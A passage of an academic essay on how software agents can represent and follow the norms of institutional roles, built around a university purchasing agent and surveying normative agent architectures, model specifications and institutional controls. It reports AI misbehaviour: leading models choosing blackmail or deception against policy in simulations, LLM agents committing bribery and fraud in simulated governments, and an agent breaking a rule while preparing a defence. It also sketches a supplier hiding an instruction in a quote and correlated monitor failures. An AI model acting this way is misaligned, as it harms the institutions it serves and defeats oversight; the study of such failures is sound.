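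The second premise requires the norms to bind within the institution, so that the university may treat an order based on two quotes as a breach, whether or not the breach is a moral wrong. For human employees, it makes no difference whether the norms bind someone through accepting a role or through occupying it, since an ordinary buyer has done both. It can make a difference for software, which may occupy a position without being able to accept one.

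### Whether a program can accept a role

An institution can decide that a certain message counts as accepting a role. If the purchasing agent sends "accept" to the university's staffing system under such a rule, it has accepted the role as far as the university is concerned. In a stricter sense, someone accepts a role only if they understand what it involves and could have refused. The purchasing agent would not meet this standard if the department had configured it to send the message. An agent that read role descriptions, weighed their duties and sometimes declined would come closer to accepting a role in this sense.

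If position alone creates the duties, they apply whether or not the holder accepts them. But something else must limit what can hold a role, since a kettle on the porter's desk does not acquire the porter's duties. A plausible limit is that the norms must be able to guide the holder. Hardimon emphasised that people identify with a role and come to treat its norms as reasons, which suggests a similar limit. If this limit is right, the second premise is true of a software agent only if the fourth, that norms can guide an agent that represents them, is also true of it.

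On a simpler view, the deployer accepts the role and uses the agent to carry it out. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* supports this arrangement. The deployer's own role obliges her to set the agent's rules in advance, and she must answer for its conduct even if she was not at fault. This also gives a creditor whose claim goes unmet someone who can pay, which a program usually cannot.

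If this answer is right, however, the second premise is false of the agent, because the three-quote rule binds the department, which keeps or breaks the rule through the agent. The premise would have to be changed to something like "an agent's conduct must meet the norms of its role, whatever its other goals, because those norms bind whoever put it in that role." This version is easier to defend because it makes no claim about what software can accept.

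If the deployer is the party that accepts the role, the case for building the norms into the agent is weaker, because it then rests almost entirely on the claim that outside controls cannot enforce them all. For example, a department that must obtain three quotes could fulfil that duty with an agent that takes the rule into account or with a payment system that rejects any order without three quotes attached, and the duty itself gives no reason to prefer either.

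An agent also doesn't learn what a role requires just because its deployer has accepted the role's commitments. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that handles correspondence for a research-group leader, whose commitments include keeping unpublished work confidential. A human assistant would learn many of these commitments through training and conversation, and the leader could ask whether the assistant understood why they mattered. Software has no such professional background, so the leader has to make the commitments explicit in a form the agent can follow.

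### Preferences and the standards of a role

A designer may care only about what the agent should aim at, not who owes the duty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. This would replace a common answer in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably on people's values, which is that a system should satisfy somebody's preferences.

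Zhi-Xuan and colleagues begin their case against preferences with a system that serves one person. What people want changes as they learn, adapt to what is available and sometimes decide to become different. It also depends on the context and the people around them. A system that serves somebody for years would therefore have to choose between that person's past, present and future preferences, and the preferences themselves do not determine which should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single numerical score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. A score for price and speed would leave out the third quote in the freezer purchase, though that purchase may look like one of these tasks.

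Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers already train systems on role standards but describe those standards as preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate higher. The raters typically judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not which answer they would enjoy most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the ratings are evidence about a standard, and that this standard is the real target of training.

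The standards of a general-purpose assistant's role describe how a good assistant behaves. It does not assume it knows what its user wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps the user decide without pretending that one option is best. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse a request to harm someone. The assistant still has to learn its user's preferences, but the standards of the role determine how it acts on them.

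A role's standards differ from preferences, even when they originate in them. The three-quote rule exists because people at the university wanted it, but once the university adopts it, it applies regardless of what those people want in a particular case. Even if every member of the committee that wrote the rule wished this freezer could arrive by Friday, the agent would still need a third quote until somebody changed the rule or granted an exception.

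A more serious problem is that the people concerned may not agree on a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers could use norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. They add that disagreement matters little where a system hardly affects outsiders, because each party can run its own. Where outsiders could suffer serious harm, they hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety rules, which they expect to be easier than agreeing how to rank every outcome. The hope is reasonable, but people who would agree to a norm have not thereby accepted it, which matters to anyone who thinks that role duties bind only through acceptance.

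The proposal is also more convincing for a university buyer, whose role has written rules and an office that interprets them, than for an assistant, whose role has neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they cannot give a definitive list of the standards for an assistant, and they leave those for society to decide. Until that happens, the developer will in practice decide what a good assistant is.

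### The vaccination-centre assistant

An agent that serves one person inside someone else's institution must handle both that person's wishes and the institution's norms. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes such an agent in a design scenario. John, who cares for a vulnerable relative, asks for an early vaccination during a shortage. He belongs to a clinic in one state but wants the appointment near his home in another. A software assistant manages his personal data and deals with the vaccination centre for him.

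The centre publishes its roles and norms in a form that software can read. The assistant looks up what the role of patient assistant requires, reasons about it and decides to take the role. It then has a duty to give the centre access to John's medical data. Kampik and colleagues note that this duty may conflict with John's preferences.

Suppose that John has told the assistant not to share his psychiatric history. The assistant then has two commitments:

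C(assistant, John, at all times, psychiatric history not shared)

C(assistant, centre, centre asks for the record, full record shared)

Once the centre asks, the assistant cannot fulfil both duties. The second premise puts the norms of a role above the agent's other goals, but it doesn't settle which role's duties come first. It protects the assistant's duty to keep John's history private as much as its duty to the centre, because the assistant owes John that privacy in its role as his assistant. Günay and Yolum allow an institution to specify that one commitment overrides another. For example, a conference can let its reviewers read papers that they could not read as authors. The centre can write such a rule for its own roles, but it cannot cancel what the assistant owes John.

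The assistant should ideally notice the conflict before it joins, when it can still ask John or negotiate with the centre without breaking a commitment to either. After it joins, Kampik and colleagues let it argue for an exception, which the agent that organises the vaccinations can grant or refuse. That agent can also change the norm. Both John's reasons and the interests of other patients matter here. If his psychiatric history affects neither his eligibility nor his safety, an exception deprives nobody of a dose. But if he hid a fact that made him ineligible, he would take a scarce dose from someone else, and a good assistant, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, would not help him do that.

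An agent may not always have time to ask. In the same scenario, a physician's agent has a dose that is about to expire, and the only person available is a close relative, whom the rules forbid it to vaccinate. Medical ethics may favour using the dose. Kampik and colleagues suggest that the agent might vaccinate the relative anyway and prepare a defence against sanctions. Preparing a defence would make sense only if the rule still applied.

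John's assistant has no such emergency. If the centre refuses an exception, John can let the assistant share his history, or he can give up the appointment. The assistant can explain the choice to him, but only the creditor of each commitment can release the assistant from it.

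## How an agent can represent the norms of its role

John's assistant could notice the clash between its two commitments only because it had information about both. The third premise requires every agent in a role to have such information and to use it when deciding what to do. Designers can write the norms as explicit rules that a program works through step by step, or in ordinary prose that a language model reads.

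### What counts as representing a norm

A purchasing script might always ask for three prices because its programmer thought three were enough to find a bargain. The script usually complies with the university's three-quote rule, but it contains no information about the rule. If the university raised the number to four, the script would still ask for three. If one supplier failed to answer, the script would order on the other two quotes, because it treats a third quote only as another chance of a lower price.

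An agent represents a norm if it meets three conditions. It holds the norm in a form that distinguishes what it must do, what it may do, what it has the power to do and what it is able to do. It recognises the situations where the norm applies. In at least some of those situations, it would choose differently if the norm were different.

A tester can check the last condition by changing only the agent's information about the norm. If told that three quotes are now necessary only above €2,000, an agent that represents the rule can order a €1,500 lens on the first good quote. A script with a setting called "quotes = 3" would also pass, since changing the number changes what it does. But it fails the condition about form, because it can only wait until the count reaches three and cannot represent an order on two quotes as possible and valid but forbidden.

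To represent a rule, an agent must do more than store it. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of people with prefrontal cortex damage who could still state rules but did not apply them. An agent can also represent a rule and break it. If a rule requires three quotes before an order, an agent that orders after getting two and then reports its own breach represents the rule better than a script that complies because all three suppliers happened to answer.

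Kibble (2007), in *Norms and accountability in multi-agent societies*, distinguishes norms from goals by their use after an agent has acted, when goals can explain the action but only norms can justify it. If a bank robber says he robs banks because they have the money, he explains his robberies but does not justify them. Similarly, the script's search for a low price explains the three quotes but cannot show that the university was entitled to them.

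Kibble also treats a norm as a class of inferences that an agent may draw, rather than as a fixed sentence such as "bank employees wear ties". An employee who is going to work may infer that he should wear a tie, but the inference fails on a dress-down Friday. Similarly, the purchasing agent's inference "the price is above €1,000, so I need three quotes" might fail if only one firm makes the item. An agent without that exception would keep waiting for two more quotes.

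### The parts of a norm and its life cycle

Viana, Lucena and Alencar (2021), in *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language*, list seven properties of a norm: its addressee, the conditions under which it starts and stops applying, its type (obligation, permission or prohibition), the state it regulates, and any rewards and punishments. The list has no separate place for a deadline, which the three-quote rule needs. With that addition, the rule looks like this:

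| Part | In the three-quote rule |
|---|---|
| Addressee | Whoever holds the role of buyer |
| Type | Duty |
| Starts to apply | A laboratory requests something above €1,000 |
| Required state | Three quotes on file |
| Deadline | The moment the buyer places the order |
| Stops applying | The laboratory withdraws the request |
| Consequence of breach | The buyer must file a waiver the same day |

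A waiver here is a form that tells the finance office why an order went out without three quotes.

A programming language for norms, which Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, extend to cover sanctions, puts most of these parts into one line:

activation condition → obligation(a, m, g, d)

Agent a must bring about the state g before the deadline d, for as long as the condition m holds. In the three-quote rule, the buyer (a) must get three quotes on file (g) before the order is placed (d), for as long as the laboratory still wants the item (m).

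The obligation becomes active when a laboratory makes an expensive request. It becomes inactive if the laboratory withdraws the request, fulfilled if the third quote arrives before the order, and unfulfilled if the order goes out first. The deadline can be an event as well as a time, so the norm excludes ordering today and collecting the third quote tomorrow, which the commitment formula could exclude only with an added prohibition.

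A record that an obligation is unfulfilled can trigger further norms. In an example from Yan and colleagues, Alice has three seconds to reach a certain state. If she misses the deadline and has no emergency, she incurs a fine, and Bob then has two seconds to apply it. If Bob fails, he faces removal from the system. The emergency exception is part of the rule about the fine, so if Alice misses the deadline in an emergency, she avoids the fine but has still failed in her duty.

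Filing the waiver is also a duty that arises from a breach, although the waiver informs the finance office and doesn't punish anyone. If an agent deleted the three-quote rule from its memory on breaking it, nothing would trigger the waiver.

### A €4,000 part and two quotes

It is Wednesday afternoon, and a laboratory needs a €4,000 replacement part by Friday. The purchasing agent has confirmed that date, and its role includes a duty to keep the delivery dates it confirms. It has quotes from two suppliers, who can deliver on Friday only if the agent orders today. A third supplier will reply tomorrow, but an order placed then will arrive on Monday. Only the finance officer can grant exceptions, and she or he is away until tomorrow.

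| Option | Duty it breaches | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Order today on two quotes | Three quotes before the order | File a waiver today |
| Split the purchase into five orders of €800 today | The same, if related orders count as one | File a waiver today |
| Wait for the third quote and order tomorrow | Delivery by Friday | None |
| Ask the finance officer for an exception tomorrow | Delivery by Friday | None |

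Any of these purchases would be valid, because €4,000 is within the agent's power. An agent that represented the €1,000 threshold, but not the counts-as rule about related orders, would wrongly conclude that it could place the five small orders without breaking a duty. Asking for an exception would normally be the best course, but here it has no advantage over waiting for the quote. The agent must therefore break one duty or the other, and it needs some basis for choosing.

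### Ranking the duties

One way to choose is to rank the considerations in advance. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes an agent with separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, whose initials give the design its name. Each component contains rules of the form "if φ, then w", each with a number.

The agent starts with a set E of observations, which no rule can override. A rule with condition φ and conclusion w is applicable if E contains φ but not the opposite of w. The agent takes the applicable rule with the lowest number, adds its conclusion to E, and repeats this until no rule adds anything new. Belief rules have the lowest numbers, so the agent works out the consequences of each addition before it considers another duty or desire. A planner then turns the finished set into actions.

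The numbers rank the agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and this ranking determines its character. Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires overrule its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. An agent is "social" if its obligations come before its desires and "selfish" if its desires come before its obligations. In a "simple-minded" agent, earlier intentions outrank both, so it sticks to its plans.

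Being social doesn't help the purchasing agent, because both of its options breach a duty. But BOID numbers individual rules, so a designer can also rank one duty above another. The agent has three relevant duties:

- Quotes: if the price is above €1,000 and there are only two quotes, do not order.
- Delivery: if the agent has confirmed Friday, order today.
- Waiver: if the agent orders on two quotes, file a waiver today.

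It also believes that an order today brings the part on Friday and that otherwise the part comes on Monday. The two possible rankings then lead to different choices:

| Step | Quotes rank above delivery | Delivery ranks above quotes |
|---|---|---|
| First duty | Adds "do not order today" | Adds "order today" |
| Belief | The part arrives on Monday | The part arrives on Friday |
| Competing duty | "Order today" contradicts the set, so it drops out | "Do not order" contradicts the set, so it drops out |
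| Waiver | Does not apply, as there is no order | Adds "file a waiver today" |
| Choice | Wait, and miss the confirmed date | Order, and file the waiver |

The waiver appears only after the agent has settled on an order, which can be too late. Broersen and colleagues use an example from Dignum and others in which Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris and cannot do both. Al must also tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task. This duty arises only once Al decides against doing the task, but it should affect that decision. Even if Bob's task is trivial, failing to warn him would make Al look unreliable.

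The full version of BOID therefore builds several complete sets of conclusions before it selects one. If the waiver system were down until Thursday, ordering would lead to two breaches (a missing quote and a missing waiver), while waiting would lead to one (a late delivery). A purchasing agent that compared these sets and chose the one with the fewest breaches would wait, even if delivery ranked first.

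Counting breaches is crude, though, because some matter more than others. A late part might ruin a month's samples, while the finance office might hardly notice a waiver that arrived a day late. Yan and colleagues describe BOID's priorities as predefined and static, so the agent will treat both delays alike unless someone writes a rule that distinguishes them. The university has to decide how much a late part matters, and BOID only applies that decision.

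### Checking every option against the norms

An agent can also examine its options before it ranks them. *NoA* (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2003) describes an architecture for agents that carry out business contracts. Obligations motivate the agent to act, prohibitions restrict it, and permissions allow certain activities. Each plan lists its effects, so the agent can compare those effects with its norms before it acts.

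Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, in *Norm Refinement*, define a plan p as consistent with the agent's norms if it passes three tests:

- p is not itself a forbidden action.
- No effect of p is a forbidden state.
- p does not undo any state that the agent has an obligation to achieve.

They then grade each obligation by the plans that would fulfil it. The obligation is strongly consistent if all those plans pass, weakly consistent if at least one does, and inconsistent if none does. The purchasing agent's duty to deliver by Friday is inconsistent, because every plan that delivers the part on time involves ordering it without three quotes.

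According to Yan and colleagues, the first version of NoA removed actions that would break a norm. In this case, that would leave the agent with no way to meet the Friday deadline, and it would miss it without having weighed the delay against the missing quote. In the later version, the agent keeps such actions on its list and marks the norms they would break, so it can decide to break a norm.

The agent can also use the marks to ask for a change in the norms. Kollingbaum and colleagues describe a research organisation that must analyse a company's data without disclosing it or exceeding a budget. One analysis service is free but requires users to publish their data, and the other is confidential but too expensive. The company can resolve the conflict by allowing disclosure or increasing the budget. Kollingbaum and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee in advance that an agent will avoid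 such conflicts, even in simple settings, so the agent should be able to find them as they arise.

They distinguish three kinds of change, each of which would help the purchasing agent. The finance office could narrow the prohibition to exclude urgent orders, or it could grant a permission that overrides the prohibition for this part alone. The laboratory could widen the obligation by accepting delivery on Monday. The agent could then order tomorrow on three quotes, which would make the obligation weakly consistent. On Wednesday afternoon only the laboratory can help, so the agent should ask the laboratory first.

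### Keeping track of a duty

If the laboratory insists on Friday and the agent orders, it has to remember the waiver. Jensen (2015), in *Model Checking AORTA*, describes a component that designers can add to an existing agent so that it can reason about the organisation it works in. AORTA keeps the organisation's rules in a store of their own, apart from the agent's beliefs and intentions. Jensen's example is a library loan:

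cond(borrower, return(Book), Deadline, borrowed(Book))

Under this conditional obligation, anyone in the role of borrower who has borrowed a book must return it by the deadline. When Bob borrows *1984*, AORTA adds an active obligation with his name and the title in it. The waiver rule fits the same pattern:

cond(buyer, waiver_filed(Order), end_of_day, two_quotes_only(Order))

AORTA goes through three phases in each cycle. One of them, the obligation check, compares the rules with the agent's current beliefs. Once the agent has ordered the part on two quotes, this check produces an active obligation to file the waiver by the end of the day.

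The next phase generates options. One is to file the waiver. Another could be to tell the laboratory that the part is on its way, because AORTA also checks for information that would benefit other agents. Other possible options are taking on or giving up a role and delegating an objective.

In the action phase, the agent selects at most one option, using rules of the form "option : context → action". One such rule could make the agent commit to filing the waiver if the form is available. The agent then uses its ordinary reasoning to fill in the form. If it hasn't filed the waiver by midnight, the next obligation check records a violation, which can trigger another rule.

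All of this depends on what the agent believes. If two of the three suppliers have the same owner and the agent doesn't know it, AORTA will record the three-quote duty as fulfilled and the agent will never ask for a waiver.

None of the three architectures represents powers. BOID groups permissions and prohibitions with obligations, NoA separates them, and AORTA's basic vocabulary covers roles, objectives and obligations. A buyer built on AORTA could keep track of its waiver but could not represent that a €7,000 order would not commit the university. It would also need counts-as rules to meet the condition about form.

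### Role norms in prose

A language-model agent can receive the university's purchasing rules verbatim, in a prompt that accompanies every task. Bandara and colleagues propose arranging such rules in four layers: global rules, rules for a workflow, rules for a particular agent and rules for a situation. Every action has to satisfy all the applicable rules. Before every consequential action, the agent reads the rules, reasons about whether they allow the action, and proceeds, corrects its plan or refers the matter to a person.

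No purchase can do that for the €4,000 part, so the agent would refer the decision to the finance officer. She is away until tomorrow, and her answer would come too late to order for Friday. Referral is usually the cautious choice, but here it would in effect put collecting quotes ahead of meeting the delivery date. The department could avoid this by adding a sentence to the prompt: "If waiting for a third quote would miss a confirmed delivery date, order and file a waiver the same day."

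Prose can also blur distinctions that the agent needs to represent, as the word "may" does in the €5,000 rule. A language model has only the sentence to interpret, so a careful author would add that an order above the limit does not bind the university.

Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can give different verdicts on the same question in different runs. For such an agent, the condition that its choice would differ if the norm did is a matter of probability. A new threshold may change what the agent does in nearly every run or in only some. Experiments are needed to measure how reliably current models respond to such changes.

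The developers of language models also publish documents about whose instructions take priority. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, the model should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators (the businesses and individuals who build products on the model), then users, but this order is not strict. The model should treat an operator rather like a trusted employer and follow reasonable instructions without asking for reasons. But operators cannot remove some protections for users. For example, the model should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere.

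The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out a chain of command. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by system rules, developers' instructions and users' instructions. Below these are guidelines, which the context can override. By default, text in a quoted document or a tool's output has no authority.

In the purchasing case, the university is the operator or developer, and the head of the laboratory is a user. If she writes "forget the quotes and order now", the university's rule on quotes prevails under either document. But the duty to keep confirmed dates also comes from the university, so ranking the parties does not settle which duty comes first, and the department still has to decide that itself.

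### Combining a language model with explicit norms

*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for teams of human programmers and software agents. Each agent has explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and can consult a language model when these are not enough, for instance to judge whether a task is feasible. The team's norms are also explicit, and each specifies two parties, a condition and a required result. For example, when the coding agent has implemented a task, the testing agent must check the code for privacy leaks.

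The language model translates between people's words and these norms. If a human team leader promises to review some code within 24 hours, the model turns the promise into a commitment in the four-part form that Singh used. The agent can then keep track of the leader's commitments as well as its own.

A separate component compares the agent's conduct with the norms at three points. It can reject or revise a goal that involves storing users' private data. It can discard a plan that writes secret access keys into the code. It can also detect an unplanned breach, such as a badly configured tool recording users' internet addresses, and delete the addresses. If an agent fails to keep a commitment, the breach creates a new commitment, such as to pass the task to another agent or a human reviewer.

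A purchasing agent could use this division of labour to handle conflicts of interest. The language model could infer from a wedding announcement that the head of the laboratory is married to a bidder, and an explicit rule could create the duty to tell the finance officer. If the model missed the connection, the rule would never apply. The agent would also have the same problem as the first version of NoA if it discarded every plan that breaks a norm, because it has no plan that fulfils both duties.

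Dam and colleagues offer a vision for the field and have built the core of a single agent. They leave normative reasoning for whole teams, and experiments to test its value, to future work.

### Explicit rules and prose compared

An auditor can ask an agent with explicit rules which obligations are active and get a complete list. She can also check the program before anyone uses it. Jensen uses model checking, in which software explores every path a program can take and tests whether a stated property always holds. One such property is

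□(I(ag, φ) → G(ag, φ))

which means that at every moment, whatever the agent ag intends is also one of its goals. A university could similarly check that every order on two quotes leads to either a waiver or a recorded violation. The number of paths can grow enormous, and the check cannot establish that the agent's beliefs about its suppliers are true.

Prose is easier for the finance officer to read than a list of predicates, and she can correct a bad sentence without a programmer. But reading the prompt doesn't tell her which sentence affected a particular choice. Bandara and colleagues want the agent to write out its reasoning before it acts, so that people can see which rules it considered. An auditor can examine this text, but it comes from the same model whose judgement is in question and might not describe what produced the choice.

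Norms written in prose have a clear advantage in cases that nobody foresaw. "Report conflicts of interest" covers a marriage, a shared holiday home and a loan between friends, while an explicit rule covers only the relationships its author listed. Lengthening the list does not solve the problem because, as Kibble's dress-down Friday example shows, another fact can always defeat the usual inference. The drawback of prose's breadth is that two runs of the same agent may disagree about whether a shared holiday home counts.

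Updating an explicit rule can be as simple as replacing €1,000 with €2,000. In AORTA the organisation's rules are separate from the agent, so the university could do this without changing the agent's program. Adding a new concept takes more work. For example, an exemption for urgent orders requires someone to define "urgent" and connect the definition to facts the agent can observe. If a language model is given its rules in prose, one new sentence may be enough, and it takes effect at once because the model rereads its rules each time. But the new sentence may contradict an old one. NoA would detect a conflict between two such norms, whereas a language model might follow either sentence without mentioning the other.

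Rules written in prose are easy to change, which also creates a risk. A supplier could hide a line in its quote saying that two quotes are enough this week. A program with explicit rules can store them where suppliers' documents can't change them, but a language model reads the quote and the rules together as text. To ignore the hidden line for the right reason, the agent has to represent who has the power to change the rule.

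## Whether controls outside the agent would be enough

A line hidden in a supplier's quote can mislead a language model, but a payment system that never reads quotes could still refuse every order above €5,000. The third premise is that such controls cannot ensure that an agent follows all the norms of its role, so the agent must represent the norms and use them to decide what to do. If outside controls were enough, the university could use a buying agent that did not represent its purchasing rules.

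### Preventing breaches and answering them

Regimentation makes it impossible for the agent to break a norm, while enforcement leaves the agent able to break it and relies on the institution to detect the breach and respond. For example, a cap in the payment system regiments a spending limit, and a monthly audit with penalties enforces it.

Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013) point out in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems* that sanctions can have different aims. A punishment should take from the agent at least as much as it gained from the breach. A library fine instead compensates for the harm, and if nobody else wants the book, the library may even prefer a late return.

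Derakhshan and colleagues also ask why a designer who could block every breach would allow any. Their main answer is that norms conflict, and the designer may be unable to specify the right choice for every situation. Even a single norm can have exceptions that justify a breach. In Britain, for example, drivers must keep to the left, but a driver who finds a landslip across the left lane should pass it carefully on the right.

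According to Singh's (2025) teaching slides in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, a norm "must be violable", so a spending cap would not count as one. The university may not mind, because it wants to limit its spending and doesn't particularly care whether the agent is obedient. But the cap gives it no evidence of what the agent would do if the cap failed.

### Electronic institutions

An especially thorough version of the opposing view predates language-model agents. In an electronic institution, agents act by sending messages, and the institution's software determines which messages take effect. In *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues give each outside agent a "governor", a program that the institution supplies and trusts, and the agent can take part only through it.

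The institution keeps a shared record of events and of every agent's obligations, permissions and prohibitions. In one example, a buyer agrees to pay 1,200 for a car. The record then contains an obligation to pay the seller 1,200 and a prohibition on asking to leave the payment stage.

A message enters the record as an attempt. If the agent has permission to send it and no prohibition applies, a rule turns the attempt into a valid move. If a prohibition applies, another rule can delete the attempt and deduct 10% of the agent's credit. If the agent sends nothing, its governor can wait for a set time and then record that the agent failed to respond.

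In a version that García-Camino and colleagues call "draconian", the governor removes all prohibited messages before the outside agent chooses. If any remaining messages are obligatory, the agent can choose only among those. The agent still fills in details such as prices and can ask the governor what its obligations are, but it doesn't need to understand them to take part. The norms are explicit and affect every choice, but the software that represents them belongs to the institution.

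### The purchasing rules under a governor

Suppose the university puts a governor between its purchasing agent and the suppliers. The spending limit is the easiest rule for it to enforce. The governor can also catch many split purchases by capping the weekly total for each supplier, though this will hold up some unrelated orders.

The rule against approving one's own orders is nearly as easy to enforce. The governor records which account raised an order and accepts approval only from a different one. But both accounts might run on the same language model. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues warn in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) that supervising models can inherit the biases of the models they watch, and that several supervisors can fail together. So the governor can guarantee that two role-holders handle each order, but not that they judge it independently.

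To enforce the three-quote rule, the governor can count the quotes and check a company register for shared owners, but it cannot determine whether a quote is serious. A supplier might quote €9,000 for a €3,200 freezer as a favour to a competitor, or quote for a model it does not intend to supply. The university could reject any price far above the others, but this would also exclude honest but expensive suppliers, and colluding bidders could keep their prices closer together.

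Conflicts of interest are even harder for the governor to detect. It could check each supplier's directors against a register of staff interests, which would show that the head of the laboratory is married to a bidder if she had declared it. But if the only evidence is a remark about her husband's firm in an email to the purchasing agent, this check would miss the conflict.

### Making breaches unprofitable

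In *Institutional AI*, a more recent proposal, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) want to put the binding rules in a public structure outside the agent. They distrust controls inside the agent partly because, in simulations, leading models chose blackmail or deception while acknowledging that this broke policy. Under their proposal, the agent could have any goals, but breaking the rules is meant to leave it worse off.

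They write the rules in a grammar that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom developed for human institutions. It has five parts, shown here for the three-quote rule with an invented penalty:

| Part | In the three-quote rule |
|---|---|
| Attribute (who) | The buyer |
| Deontic (must, may or must not) | Must not |
| Aim (what) | Place an order |
| Condition (when) | The price is above €1,000 and there are fewer than three quotes |
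| Or else (consequence) | The buyer loses its ordering access for a week |

Without the deontic and the consequence, the statement would only describe a strategy. With the deontic but no consequence, it would be what Crawford and Ostrom call a norm, and adding the consequence makes it a rule. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training and prompts give an agent only norms in this sense, which it may override under pressure, so the institution has to supply the consequence.

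A document called a manifest lists the rules. A program called the Oracle compares the agents' logged actions and messages with the manifest, and another called the Controller imposes the sanctions. A governance graph shows every standing an agent can have and what moves it from one to another. The simplest graph has two standings, active and suspended, so trivial and serious breaches get the same penalty. A graph with four standings lets an agent go from active to warned, fined and suspended, with a way back from each penalty.

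The reasoning behind the sanctions comes from game theory. If the agents' combined choices are *a*, then agent *i* receives

uᵢᴵ(a) = uᵢ(a) − Sᵢ(a)

where uᵢ(a) is its payoff without the institution and Sᵢ(a) is its sanction. If S exceeds the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rules alone, no agent has a reason to do so. Suppose that the purchasing agent's developer scores it on speed and cost, and that ordering on two quotes earns it 20 extra points. A penalty of 25 points would make waiting the better choice.

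This calculation assumes that every breach is penalized. If the Oracle detects only one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 80 points to deter an agent that considers its chances of being caught. If an unreported conflict of interest leaves no sign in the logs, no penalty is large enough to deter the agent.

A fine also deters only an agent that expects it and wants to avoid it. Such an agent must hold some information about the rule, even if only the penalty for breaking it. Pierucci and colleagues nearly concede this when they list, as an advantage of simple graphs, that agents can internalise them more easily. And an agent that only weighs the penalty against the gain will break the rule when the gain is larger. If the department plans to replace the buyer on Friday, the buyer loses nothing from a week's suspension that starts that day. Suspension still prevents further orders, even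 from an agent that doesn't know why its login has stopped working.

The proposal has an advantage when there are many agents. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and any pair might behave badly together even if each agent is harmless alone. Pierucci and colleagues would check the graph once and then track only the standing of each agent. However, that check includes whether the sanctions exceed the possible gains, which depend on what the agents can achieve together. Pierucci and colleagues accept that their approach moves the alignment problem from designing agents to designing institutions. Their paper develops the theory, and they report experiments with simulated markets separately.

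### Dividing the work and limiting what each agent sees

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a working system in which seven language-model agents write documents, and which relies on restricted access instead of penalties. One agent, the Composer, drafts a text from a set of sources. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and returns it if a claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft out of 100, and the draft needs 85 to pass. The Critic has no function for opening the sources, so it cannot read them even if instructed to. It therefore has to judge the argument as written, without using the sources to fill gaps.

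Of the 474 projects Waites reports on, 327 were completed, 86 failed, 60 were abandoned and one was still running. The Corroborator judged that 381 of 733 documents (52%) contained at least one unsupported claim. In the 98 projects with complete scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points from first draft to last. Projects took 4.3 rounds on average.

In one project, the Composer had to write a literature review from a search transcript that contained only titles, authors and snippets. It first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. It then asked for clarification, which also failed. Next it wrote a plain bibliography, which the Corroborator accepted but the Critic scored at 28. The Composer then refused to invent a synthesis and proposed four alternatives. That response scored 85, and a more developed version of the refusal scored 92.

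These results do not establish that separating the roles caused the improvement, because Waites, as he acknowledges, did not compare the system with one that lacked the separation. Verdicts decided by coin toss would also split about evenly, so the nearly even split is weak support for his view that the Corroborator discriminates well. The rise in scores is partly a result of the design, since drafts go back for revision until the Critic's score reaches 85. All the agents used models from one family, people supervised the work throughout, and the system drafted the paper about itself.

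The design also relies on norms that the agents themselves hold. Restricted access prevents the Critic from reading the sources but doesn't make it a good critic, and the Corroborator has to recognise what counts as support for a claim. Similarly, if the university appointed a second agent to judge whether quotes are serious, the buyer might not need a standard for seriousness, but the second agent would.

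### Corruption in simulated governments

An institution's structure may also affect how agents behave when nothing blocks them. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) simulated governments in which each agent played a body such as a treasury or a parliament. They compared three simplified regimes that do not represent real countries. The "communist" regime concentrates executive authority. The "socialist" one has an elected government, a parliament, a constitutional court and a formal role for labour organisations. The "federal" one separates the branches of government and includes an audit office and courts.

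A separate language model judged 28,112 segments of the transcripts. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment contained rule-breaking or abuse above set levels of seriousness and confidence. The table shows the share of runs with a governance failure and, in brackets, the share with severe corruption, such as serious bribery or fraud.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
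|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 87.5% (50%) | 30% (10%) | 75% (16.7%) |
| claude-4-5-sonnet | 40% (10%) | 10% (0%) | 80% (40%) |
| qwen3.5-0.8b | 100% (60%) | 70% (30%) | 90% (50%) |
| qwen3.5-2b | 100% (70%) | 100% (80%) | 90% (70%) |
| qwen3.5-4b | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| qwen3.5-9b | 100% (80%) | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) |

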